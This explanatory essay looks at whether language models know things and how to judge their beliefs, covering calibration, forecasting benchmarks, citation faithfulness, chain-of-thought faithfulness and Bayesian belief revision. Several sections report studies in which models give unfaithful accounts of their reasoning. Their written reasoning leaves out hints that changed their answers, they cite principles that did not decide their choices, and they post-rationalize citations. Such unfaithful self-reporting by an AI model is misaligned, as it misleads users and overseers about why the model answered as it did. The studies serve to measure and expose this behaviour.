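Knowledge requires truth as well as justification. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people on whether language models know things. About half of the respondents were philosophers and over a third were computer scientists.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
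| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The percentages are rough because only about 50 philosophers answered, and the answers concern the models of 2024. The two professions also favoured different definitions of knowledge. About half the computer scientists agreed that a true belief is enough, while about half the philosophers disagreed. The most popular definition among the philosophers, which 62 per cent accepted, was that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue, such as forming a belief out of concern for the truth.

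In a small test by Fierro and colleagues, whether Llama 3 knew that platypuses are mammals depended on the definition of knowledge. The model said that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Under a strict definition that requires consistent beliefs, it does not know that platypuses are mammals. But when the researchers asked it to explain step by step, it correctly described the features of mammals and treated the platypus as an unusual case. If knowledge is justified true belief, that explanation could supply the justification. However, the model wrote the explanation only when asked, so the explanation may have played no part in the original answer.

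Fierro and colleagues list other possible justifications for a model's belief: tracing it to particular training documents, citing sources, or showing that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. They found no agreement on which of these is good enough.

### The origins objection

If developers had trained the model on text that leaned the other way, it would assert the opposite just as firmly. According to the origins objection, the model's assertion is therefore evidence about its training text but not about the minimum wage.

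The premise is well supported, since Slocum et al. and Waight et al. both changed what models assert by changing the models' training text.

One reply is that the same is true of people. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the causes that make someone a churchman in London would have made the same person a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that students of his generation mostly accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language if they studied at Oxford and mostly rejected it if they studied at Harvard. He suspected that he too would have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. If facts like these made a belief unjustified, hardly anyone would be justified in believing that the Earth goes round the Sun, because most people accept it on authority.

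This shows that the objection would also rule out beliefs we consider justified, but it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are justified. Mill, after all, was criticizing people who never question the opinions around them.

A better reply is that justification depends more on whether the text would have been different if the facts had been different. The objection is instead about what the model would say if the text were different and the facts the same. If Lyon were the capital of France, books would record that, and the model's answer would be Lyon. If the Sun were causing recent warming, the upper atmosphere should have warmed along with the lower. Instruments show that it has cooled, and the scientific literature reflects those readings. By contrast, a newspaper that praises the government whatever it does gives a model no information about how well the government is doing.

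Suppose a model is given 100 disputed claims, half of them true, and asserts whichever ones its training text favours. If the text favours 45 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones, 90 per cent of the model's 50 assertions are right. If the text favours 28 true claims and 22 false ones, the model still makes 50 assertions, perhaps just as firmly, but only 56 per cent of them are right.

So the objection defeats only some of a model's beliefs. It has little force against a belief about the cause of global warming, but much more against anything learned mainly from propaganda. The minimum wage is an intermediate case, because economists do respond to data, but each of the two main theories would have produced a large literature whether or not it was true. Training on raters' preferences further weakens the link between the model's belief and the facts, since raters may like an answer regardless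 of what happened to employment.

The model's tone does little to help tell these cases apart, but comparing its answers across languages sometimes can. The war in Ukraine had the same causes whatever language you ask in, so the differences Chupilkin found between languages cannot reflect differences in the facts.

### Calibration without an answer key

Even if nobody can trace where a model's belief came from, researchers may be able to check how often beliefs it holds with that much confidence turn out true. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a 70 per cent probability are true.

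Two measures are common. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, forecasters minimize their expected score by stating their real credence, for the same reason that the payment scheme described earlier rewards honesty. The expected calibration error groups answers with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of claims that were true, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

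Suppose four people assess the same ten claims, of which eight are true.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every claim | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% for every claim | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the eight true claims, 10% for the two false ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The person who says 80 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a true claim from a false one. The person in the last row is slightly too cautious but far more useful. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that, in general, a lower calibration error does not imply a lower Brier score, so it is worth reporting both.

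Each formula needs a value for y, which nobody can supply for a contested fact. This is a problem for both training and testing. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that rewarding a model according to rules like the Brier score improved its accuracy and calibration on 965 new questions, but such training requires known outcomes. Measuring calibration on settled facts doesn't solve the problem, because the model may only be tracking what most texts agree on. Testing a probe on settled facts has the same limitation.

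#### Forecasts

Forecasting is the most developed substitute, because nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when it is asked, but everybody can look it up later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, on a continuing test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026.

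One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, emphasizes this in *Not So Fast*. Dominus (2026) raises a worry in *The Copier Line* that matters more for contested facts. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, forecasters in the test see the current market price, and none of the 527 tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten it. A system could therefore do well by copying the crowd, but on a contested fact we want to know whether the crowd is right.

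*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models while withholding market prices from them. The models answered 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and could search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a Brier score of about 0.17 and a calibration error of 0.058. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate but had a calibration error of 0.110. On the 54 questions that matched a prediction market, the leading models were about as accurate as the market.

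The failures are more relevant here than the averages. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than if they had always answered 50 per cent, whether or not they could search. When the published consensus was wrong, as when forecasts all overestimated a film's opening takings, searching returned the same wrong consensus. On geopolitics, searching helped little or even made forecasts worse, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions. The material on most contested facts looks similar. The two GPT-6 models declined to answer some of the political questions, so their scores exclude those questions.

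Models do not always match human forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18 on 568 questions, while the community on the forecasting website Metaculus scored 0.084. All three models were overconfident at mid-range probabilities, and events they gave about a 50 per cent chance usually happened less often than that.

Even a perfect forecasting record would not establish that a model is right about a policy's effects. We can check a forecast of next year's restaurant employment in California against official statistics, but those statistics will not show what employment would have been without a rise in the minimum wage, which is what the dispute is about.

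#### Settled disputes and expert surveys

Disputes that have since been settled offer a closer test. In the 1980s doctors disagreed about whether bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, and bacteria turned out to be the cause. One could give a model only what people had published by 1985, ask for its credence, and score the answer. But the text used to train today's models already includes the outcome. Wang and colleagues note that restricting a model's searches cannot remove what it learned in training, so they used only events from after the models' training data ended. To test models on disputes, researchers would have to either train models on older text alone or wait for recent disputes to be settled. Settled disputes are also not a fair sample, because they tend to be the ones that better evidence could settle.

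Expert surveys can be used to check a model's beliefs without waiting for a question to be resolved. If a model gives 90 per cent to a claim on which economists divide evenly, its confidence is probably misplaced. But the share of experts who accept a claim is not the same as the probability they give it. If every economist thought a claim 60 per cent likely, they might all answer yes in a yes-or-no survey, and a model that gave the claim 100 per cent would be badly overconfident. Surveys that ask experts for probabilities avoid this problem. However, comparing a model with them still measures its agreement with experts rather than its accuracy, and a model may match a published survey simply because the survey was in its training data.

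I would rank these substitutes by how well they fit the question. Good forecasting is evidence that a model handles uncertainty sensibly, and disagreement with expert opinion is a useful warning, but neither can confirm that a model is right to have 60 per cent credence in a claim about the minimum wage.

### Citations that support and citations that explain

A citation seems to offer a more direct check, because the reader can open the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write that answer and then cite any document that supports it. The citation is correct but not faithful,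 because the model would have given the same answer without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

They tested for it with Command R+, a model that Cohere designed to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, usually two to four words, added it to a different document that did not otherwise support the claim, and asked again. The model cited the altered document 57 per cent of the time when the document looked relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 12 per cent of the time when the document was random.

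Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still there.

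The control was to run the same documents without the planted words and subtract the rate at which the model cited the passage anyway. In one version of the test, the words were planted in passages the model already cited for something else. The model had cited all of these passages before planting and cited them 79 to 90 per cent of the time afterwards, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words drew the citations. In the main version, where the model had not already cited the passage, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 14, 9 and 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

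Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense, because an agent that answers correctly earns the full reward even if its citation is wrong.

The experiments show that a few matching words can be enough to get a passage cited. But the measured rates are not quite the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. Also, a citation that moves after the words are planted may have been faithful before.

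A model might hold a trained-in belief that the minimum wage causes only small job losses, and cite a study that agrees. A reader can check whether the study supports the claim, and some citations fail this check, as health answers show. But even if the study does support the claim, the reader doesn't know whether the model would have changed its answer if the study had found large losses, or whether it left out five other studies that found them.

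### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A model's explanation of its answer is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it states what caused the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that models' explanations of themselves are faithful. One is that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the model may explain a different decision from the one the user asked about.

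Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether the written reasoning of 12 such models, all with openly available weights, mentioned what influenced their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint.

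Across 10,276 such switches, models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning 69.7 per cent of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. By type of hint, they acknowledged the stolen key in 79.4 per cent of cases, the professor in 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent but reports that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025) found 39 per cent. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference. It is safer to conclude that models often leave out a real influence than to rely on any one figure.

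Users may see even less, because many products hide the reasoning or show only a summary, often leaving users with just the final answer. Young searched for keywords related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which draws on the same experiment, found a mismatch between reasoning and answer in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases. The rate ranged from 19.6 per cent for one model to 94.7 per cent for another.

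The hint about the professor is the most relevant to contested facts. An expert's opinion is legitimate evidence, and a model may be right to give it some weight. But if the answer then presents three economic arguments and leaves out the professor, the user will overestimate the evidence behind it. Models also sometimes note in their reasoning that a statistic is bad and rely on it anyway, so admitting a problem doesn't guarantee that the model corrected for it.

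#### Do explanations predict behaviour?

Planted hints are an artificial kind of influence, so other researchers test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure was

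gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The models' explanations of themselves reduced prediction errors by between 11 and 37 per cent. A 30 per cent reduction, for example, would raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent. These explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

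But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight, citing a sensible-sounding principle against active intervention. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the principle had not decided its choice.

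In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for the real causes of a model's answers by editing the prompt. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It was misled by the names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the effects of such edits, so for now, changing the input and observing the answer seems more dependable.

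None of this research used questions like those about the minimum wage, but the results are compatible with each other. Explanations contain information about what influences a model, but they often omit something, and the omissions are hard to spot from the text alone.

### Reading a well-argued answer

Whether an argument is the model's real reason matters when the reader can't check everything the argument depends on. In a mathematical proof, everything the reader needs is on the page, and a correct proof is correct however the model came to write it. But with an argument about the minimum wage, the reader can check each study it cites and still has to trust that the model chose fairly among dozens of others. If the model's real reason was a hint in the question or a slight preference among raters, it may have chosen the studies to fit its conclusion.

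A good argument from a capable model is weak evidence that its conclusion is true, because the model can write a good argument for either side. A user can conclude that a respectable case for the claim exists, and can rely on the parts that can be checked. But the user can't conclude that the other side's case is worse, or that the model would have answered differently if its stated reasons were false.

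Users can test that last point. Someone who asked about the minimum wage and mentioned that they own a restaurant can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning it. If the answer changes, the restaurant was influencing it. They can also give the model the study it cited with the result reversed, making clear that the case is hypothetical, and ask what it would then conclude. If the answer stays the same, the study probably had little influence on it, though a model with plenty of other evidence might reasonably keep its view.

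## How far should new evidence move a belief, and how far does it move a model?

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.30 to the claim that a particular rise in the minimum wage caused job losses. A user then attaches a new study that found job losses. The model should become more confident in the claim, and probability theory gives a rule for how much more.

### Bayes' rule

The size of the change depends on how likely the study was to find job losses if the rise reduced employment, and how likely it was to find them if the rise did not. Even a careful study can miss real losses or report false ones, because employment changes for many other reasons. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

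Bayes' rule is simplest when stated in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A credence of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Doubling the odds gives 0.86, which is a credence of 0.86/1.86, or about 0.46. The study should therefore raise the model's credence considerably, but the model should still assign a slightly higher probability to the rise having eliminated no jobs.

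People often forget to ask how likely the finding was if the claim is false. If the researchers' method would have shown losses whatever had happened, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the study should not move the model. Strong conclusions need much stronger evidence than people might expect. To raise its probability for the claim from 0.30 to 0.90, the model would need a likelihood ratio of 21. A second study with a ratio of 2 would raise that probability only from 0.46 to 0.63, provided the two studies don't share their errors.

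The best-known argument for the rules of probability is about betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. This person would spend $75 on a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 on one that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $105 to get $100. Philosophers have extended the argument to changes of credence over time.

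A model has no money to lose, so an argument from accuracy suits it better than one from betting losses. Credences of 0.725 in a claim and 0.275 in its negation have a slightly smaller total squared error than credences of 0.75 and 0.30, whether the claim is true or false. Anyone who relies on the model's answers has a reason to want the smaller error.

### Starting points, and disputes about the evidence

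Bayes' rule specifies how the model should revise its credence of 0.30, but it doesn't justify starting there. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. A prior is a credence held before the new evidence arrives. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased. For example, credence should be divided evenly among the possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

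A model's prior on the minimum wage comes from its training text and from raters' preferences, and neither is a reliable guide to the policy's effect on employment. The prior matters a lot when there is little evidence. A second model that started at 0.70 would end at 0.82 after the same study, compared with 0.46 for the first. After five independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the two models would be at 0.93 and 0.99, so their starting points would hardly matter.

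That convergence depends on both models giving each study the same weight, and economists often disagree about that weight. Suppose a reader thinks a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study would find losses with probability 0.8 if they are real and 0.2 if they are not. A worthless one would find them half the time either way. The reader should average the probabilities, which gives 0.65 if the losses are real and 0.35 if they are not, and then divide the first by the second. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, which raises a credence of 0.30 to 0.44.

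The finding is also evidence about the study's quality. A reader who began with a credence of 0.30 in job losses should now think the study 43 per cent likely to be sound, because it found something that reader considered improbable. A reader who began at 0.70 should put that probability at 55 per cent. The two readers agreed about the study's quality before they saw the result and disagree afterwards, although both followed Bayes' rule. Trusting a study less because of what it found therefore isn't always biased, but people can easily use the same reasoning as an excuse to ignore unwelcome results.

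Sometimes the model is unsure what the study found, perhaps because it has read only a news report. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that some Bayesians follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in extending the rule to uncertain evidence. The model works out its credence given each possible finding, then averages these credences, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that finding. With the original figures of 0.6 and 0.3, its credence should be 0.46 if the study found losses and 0.20 if it found none. If it is 80 per cent sure that the study found losses, its new credence is 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.20, or about 0.41.

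### When one revision forces others

Changing one belief often means changing others. Suppose a model believes that wage bills rose sharply and that employers cut jobs when this happens, so it concludes that jobs were lost. Reliable payroll records then show that no jobs were lost. The model can't keep both premises, but the records don't show which one is false.

Bayes' rule can handle this in principle, but it needs a credence for every combination of claims. Three claims have 8 combinations, and 30 claims have over a billion. The AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, needs no numbers because it treats each claim as either believed or not. To revise, one adds the new belief and keeps as many of the old ones as consistency allows. In the example, the model must drop one of its two beliefs about wage bills and employers, but it has no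 reason to revise its belief about when the law took effect.

Gärdenfors proposed that people should first give up the beliefs that are least "entrenched", meaning least useful for explaining other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that this usually favours keeping a law of nature over a single observation. By this standard, the model would keep its general rule about employers and conclude that wage bills did not rise sharply. But economists disagree about the general rule, and the wage bills may be on record. AGM limits how much the model may change its beliefs, but it doesn't settle which belief is wrong.

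Which beliefs a person should give up also depends on why they hold them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob thinks Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. Asking them beforehand how Smith would vote would not have revealed this difference.

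AGM's most controversial basic rule for revision is that one must always accept the new information. That would be a bad rule for a model whose users can type anything. Later versions of the theory let a person reject a claim that conflicts with certain core beliefs, or accept only part of it. For instance, a model could accept that a study found job losses without accepting that the minimum wage caused them.

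#### Do models revise this way?

The first tests of belief revision in models were fairly simple. In 2024, Wilie and colleagues published Belief-R, which tested about 30 models by giving them some premises, letting them draw a conclusion, and then adding a premise that might or might not undermine that conclusion. The models generally struggled, and those that were good at revising their conclusions when necessary often revised them when they shouldn't have.

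*AGM-Bench* later tested seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they often changed more beliefs than they needed to, including some unrelated to the new information. After several revisions in a row, they also held on to claims that had been withdrawn. The models trained specifically for reasoning did better on single revisions but got worse faster over a series of them.

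Developers face the same problem when they use model editing to correct one fact in a model without retraining it. They adjust the weights until the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is a belief revision problem, with difficulties that philosophers have not solved. For example, if a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else. The right response depends on the model's other beliefs, so two models could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same edit. An edit also usually comes without a source or any evidence, so it is unclear how firmly the model should hold the new belief.

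To test editing against an exact standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world of 100,000 facts in which some facts made others more likely. For instance, where people had studied affected their probable occupations. They trained a small model on text about this world and calculated what an ideal Bayesian would believe after each edit. The edited model always gave the new answer when asked about the edited fact. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model answered that question correctly only 1 per cent of the time. After an edit to one woman's place of study, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the inference.

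A larger model might do better than this one, which had only 83 million weights. How the fact is taught also seems to matter. These edits trained the model on a single sentence, whereas Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of varied documents and got them to use the implanted claims in other tasks.

### Confidence when the evidence is good, bad or irrelevant

Most users give a model new information as text to read and never edit its weights. *From Evidence to Belief* tested how such text affects a model's confidence by attaching different kinds of passages to questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions.

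| Passage given to the model | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 73% |
| A true passage that supports the answer | 0.99 | 91.5% |
| The same passage with false sentences added | 0.98 | 90.5% |
| A passage that reaches the right answer by guesswork | 0.90 | 88% |
| A passage about something else | 0.86 | 70% |
| A false passage | 0.88 | 67.5% |

A true passage raised the model's confidence, as it should under Bayes' rule. An irrelevant passage has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should have left confidence unchanged. Someone who knows that mitochondria supply a cell's energy has no reason to doubt it after reading about a flat tyre. Yet the model's confidence fell. The drop was larger for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, from 0.85 to 0.71, and its accuracy fell from 67 to 53 per cent. Perhaps the models treated the passage as the source to answer from, and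 their confidence fell because it didn't contain the answer.

The results for false passages are harder to interpret. On maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo was 93 per cent confident after reading false working but got only 2 per cent of the answers right. However, models in this experiment report their confidence in whatever answer they give, so we would expect high confidence from a model that believes the false passage and switches to the wrong answer. The confidence figures don't separately measure the mistake of trusting the passage.

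For contested facts, the most worrying result in *From Evidence to Belief* is that GPT-4o stayed almost as confident when false sentences were added to a passage, even though the passage then contradicted itself. That confidence was justified, because the questions were about school science and GPT-4o mostly knew the answers already. On contested topics like the minimum wage, a contradiction between two passages is often the most important thing to notice. *From Evidence to Belief* did not test such topics, and both of the models it tested are now old.

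### The same belief can carry different weights

Confidence alone doesn't show how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose a coin has an unknown tendency to land heads, and every possible tendency is equally likely to begin with. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

One head in two tosses gives a probability of 2/4, or 0.5, that the next toss lands heads, and twenty heads in forty gives 21/42, also 0.5. If the next toss does land heads, the first probability rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or 0.51. The two beliefs start at the same probability but differ in weight, meaning how much new evidence it takes to move them.

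This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the strength of a piece of evidence depends on what one already knows. As evidence about the next toss, the new head has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for someone who has seen two tosses and about 1.05 for someone who has seen forty. Similarly, a credence of 0.5 in a claim about the minimum wage might come from having read almost nothing or from having read many studies with conflicting results, and one more study should usually matter much less in the second case.

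In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the weight of beliefs about coins in nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. They set the beliefs in six ways. Two of these alter a model's internal activity, so the researchers could use them only on models they ran themselves.

| How they set the belief | What the model received | What the belief should be worth |
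|---|---|---|
| Record | Up to 64 tosses, written out in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The number of heads and tails | The number of tosses |
| Report | A source's estimate and how often that source had been right | Depends on the source's reliability |
| Instruction | An instruction to assume a certain probability | No number of tosses should change it |
| Steering | A record, plus a change to internal activity that imitates a record with more heads or tails | The same as the record it imitates |
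| Transplant | A record of 8 tosses, with internal activity copied from the end of a record of 64 | 64 tosses |

They then added new tosses, usually sixteen, and measured how strongly the model's answer depended on the old evidence and on the new. The weight is

number of new tosses × (effect of old evidence / effect of new evidence).

An ideal observer who has seen 64 old tosses and 16 new ones gives the old evidence a weight of 64, four times the weight of the new.

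The nine models were often far from this. Depending on the model, 64 tosses received the weight of between 20 and 53 when presented as a record, and of between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. If half of the 64 tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are, an ideal observer would put the probability of heads at 0.55. An observer who treated the old tosses as only 9 would put it at 0.65, and one who treated them as 151 would put it at 0.52.

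In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues selected records and summaries that had led a model to the same estimate, then followed each with the same sixteen tosses. In five of the six models they ran themselves, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The estimate based on the summary moved further in four of these models and the estimate based on the record moved further in one, so developers can't fix the problem with a single correction.

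The wording of the question also mattered. The same evidence should carry the same weight whether a model is asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. But the largest model treated a summary of 64 tosses as worth 9 tosses when asked for the expected number and 25 when asked for the probability. Every model told to assume a certain probability kept to it when asked for the expected number, but four moved away from it when asked for the probability.

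Changing a model's internal activity could change its answer without giving the new answer the right weight. Steering two small models changed their predictions as intended, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. A larger model kept the steered belief about as well as a natural one. Copying activity from a long record did not transfer that record's weight in the two models where the researchers could test this.

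Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of the evidence behind a belief and re-estimate the amount from the text each time they answer. This fits the results from three of the models when they reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67, whether the model had read a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

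Among commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record it summarized, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64. The test could not show whether these two models had counted the evidence before answering, and the reasoning step in Claude Opus 5.5 cannot be switched off.

This matters for assistants that compress long conversations into notes. An assistant that read twenty minimum wage studies may later remember only that the evidence was mixed, and then give too much or too little weight to the next study. Writing down the number of studies would help only partly because studies, unlike coin tosses, might differ greatly in quality or all use the same data.

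### Can models learn to update better?

Two studies suggest that training can improve how models update. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recommending flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round the model chose one of three flights and then learned which the user preferred. A good assistant would gradually work out how much the user cared about price, duration and so on. Most models improved little after the first round, and asking them to reason step by step did not help much.

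The researchers also wrote a program that followed Bayes' rule exactly. They trained some models on the program's recommendations and others on the correct answers. Before this training, Gemma 2 9B chose the right flight 37 per cent of the time after five rounds, barely better than guessing. Training on the correct answers raised this to 61 per cent, and training on the program's recommendations raised it to 76 per cent, close to the program's 81 per cent.

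Models learned better from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, than from answers that were always right, because the recommendations showed how to reason from the evidence. A perfect answer in the first round doesn't show this, since nobody could yet know the user's preferences. The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training, such as shopping for real products, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 54 to 73 per cent. With human users, who did not always choose according to their stated preferences, the trained models did better than the Bayesian program.

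Updating well also means knowing when not to change a belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) counts a change in a model's stated views or actions as a belief shift even if the model was only reading and nobody was trying to persuade it. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a test that separates three mistakes: changing a belief when the evidence has not changed, failing to change it when the evidence has, and letting irrelevant remarks influence it.

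In one of its tasks, the model tries to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. If it learns that 3, 8, 1 fits the rule, it should eliminate "the numbers must ascend" and keep "the sum must be greater than 10". If a correction later says that 3, 8, 1 does not fit, the model should bring back the ascending rule and eliminate the sum rule. The second task is similar, but the model looks for faults in an electrical circuit. A computer can calculate exactly which possibilities remain after every step.

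Qwen3.5-9B failed to update in 60 per cent of the rule problems that contained a correction. A problem counted as failed if the model made the mistake in any of several attempts. Instructions to keep track of the evidence raised the figure to 69 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which gave the model more reward the closer its list of remaining possibilities came to the correct one, reduced it to 8 per cent. Training a model only on the number rules also reduced its failures to update on the circuits, from 63 to 21 per cent. Across two models, both tasks and all three kinds of mistake, reinforcement learning reduced failures by an average of 71 per cent.

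The training also made models better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, such as appeals to authority, although it included no such remarks. These are easy to identify in a puzzle, but in a real conversation a user's comment may combine a useful correction with an opinion or a complaint. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much could miss the correction.

Developers can't apply either method directly to the minimum wage, because both need a computer to calculate the right belief at every step. They could still train a model on artificial problems and hope that the skill carries over, as it did from flights to shopping. But the model would still have to judge how likely a study was to find job losses if there were none, and economists disagree about that.

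## When sources disagree, which should a model believe?

A user asks a model whether last year's rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in their state. The model searches and finds a labour department report showing no job losses, a newspaper article describing heavy losses, and two economists who disagree. The model can combine these sources using Bayes' rule, but it must first decide how much to trust each one. People without expertise face the same problem whenever experts disagree.

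### Choosing between experts without being one

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to choose between two experts. A model can check part of each kind.

| Evidence | What a model can check | What it usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether an objection goes unanswered | Whether every technical premise is true |
| Agreement from other experts | How many are on each side | Whether they reached their views separately |
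| Credentials and other assessments of the experts | Degrees, posts, peer review | Whether those who gave them judged well |
| Interests and biases | Declared funding and employers | Hidden interests, or a bias shared by a whole field |
| Track record | Past claims with known outcomes | Success on questions nobody has settled |

A non-expert can rarely judge an economist's technical premises, but can sometimes judge how well the economist answers objections. An economist who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who leaves most unanswered. This is weak evidence, however. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack debating skill. A model has one advantage over Goldman's non-expert, because its training covered a lot of technical literature and it can sometimes check a premise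 itself, for instance by recalculating a statistic.

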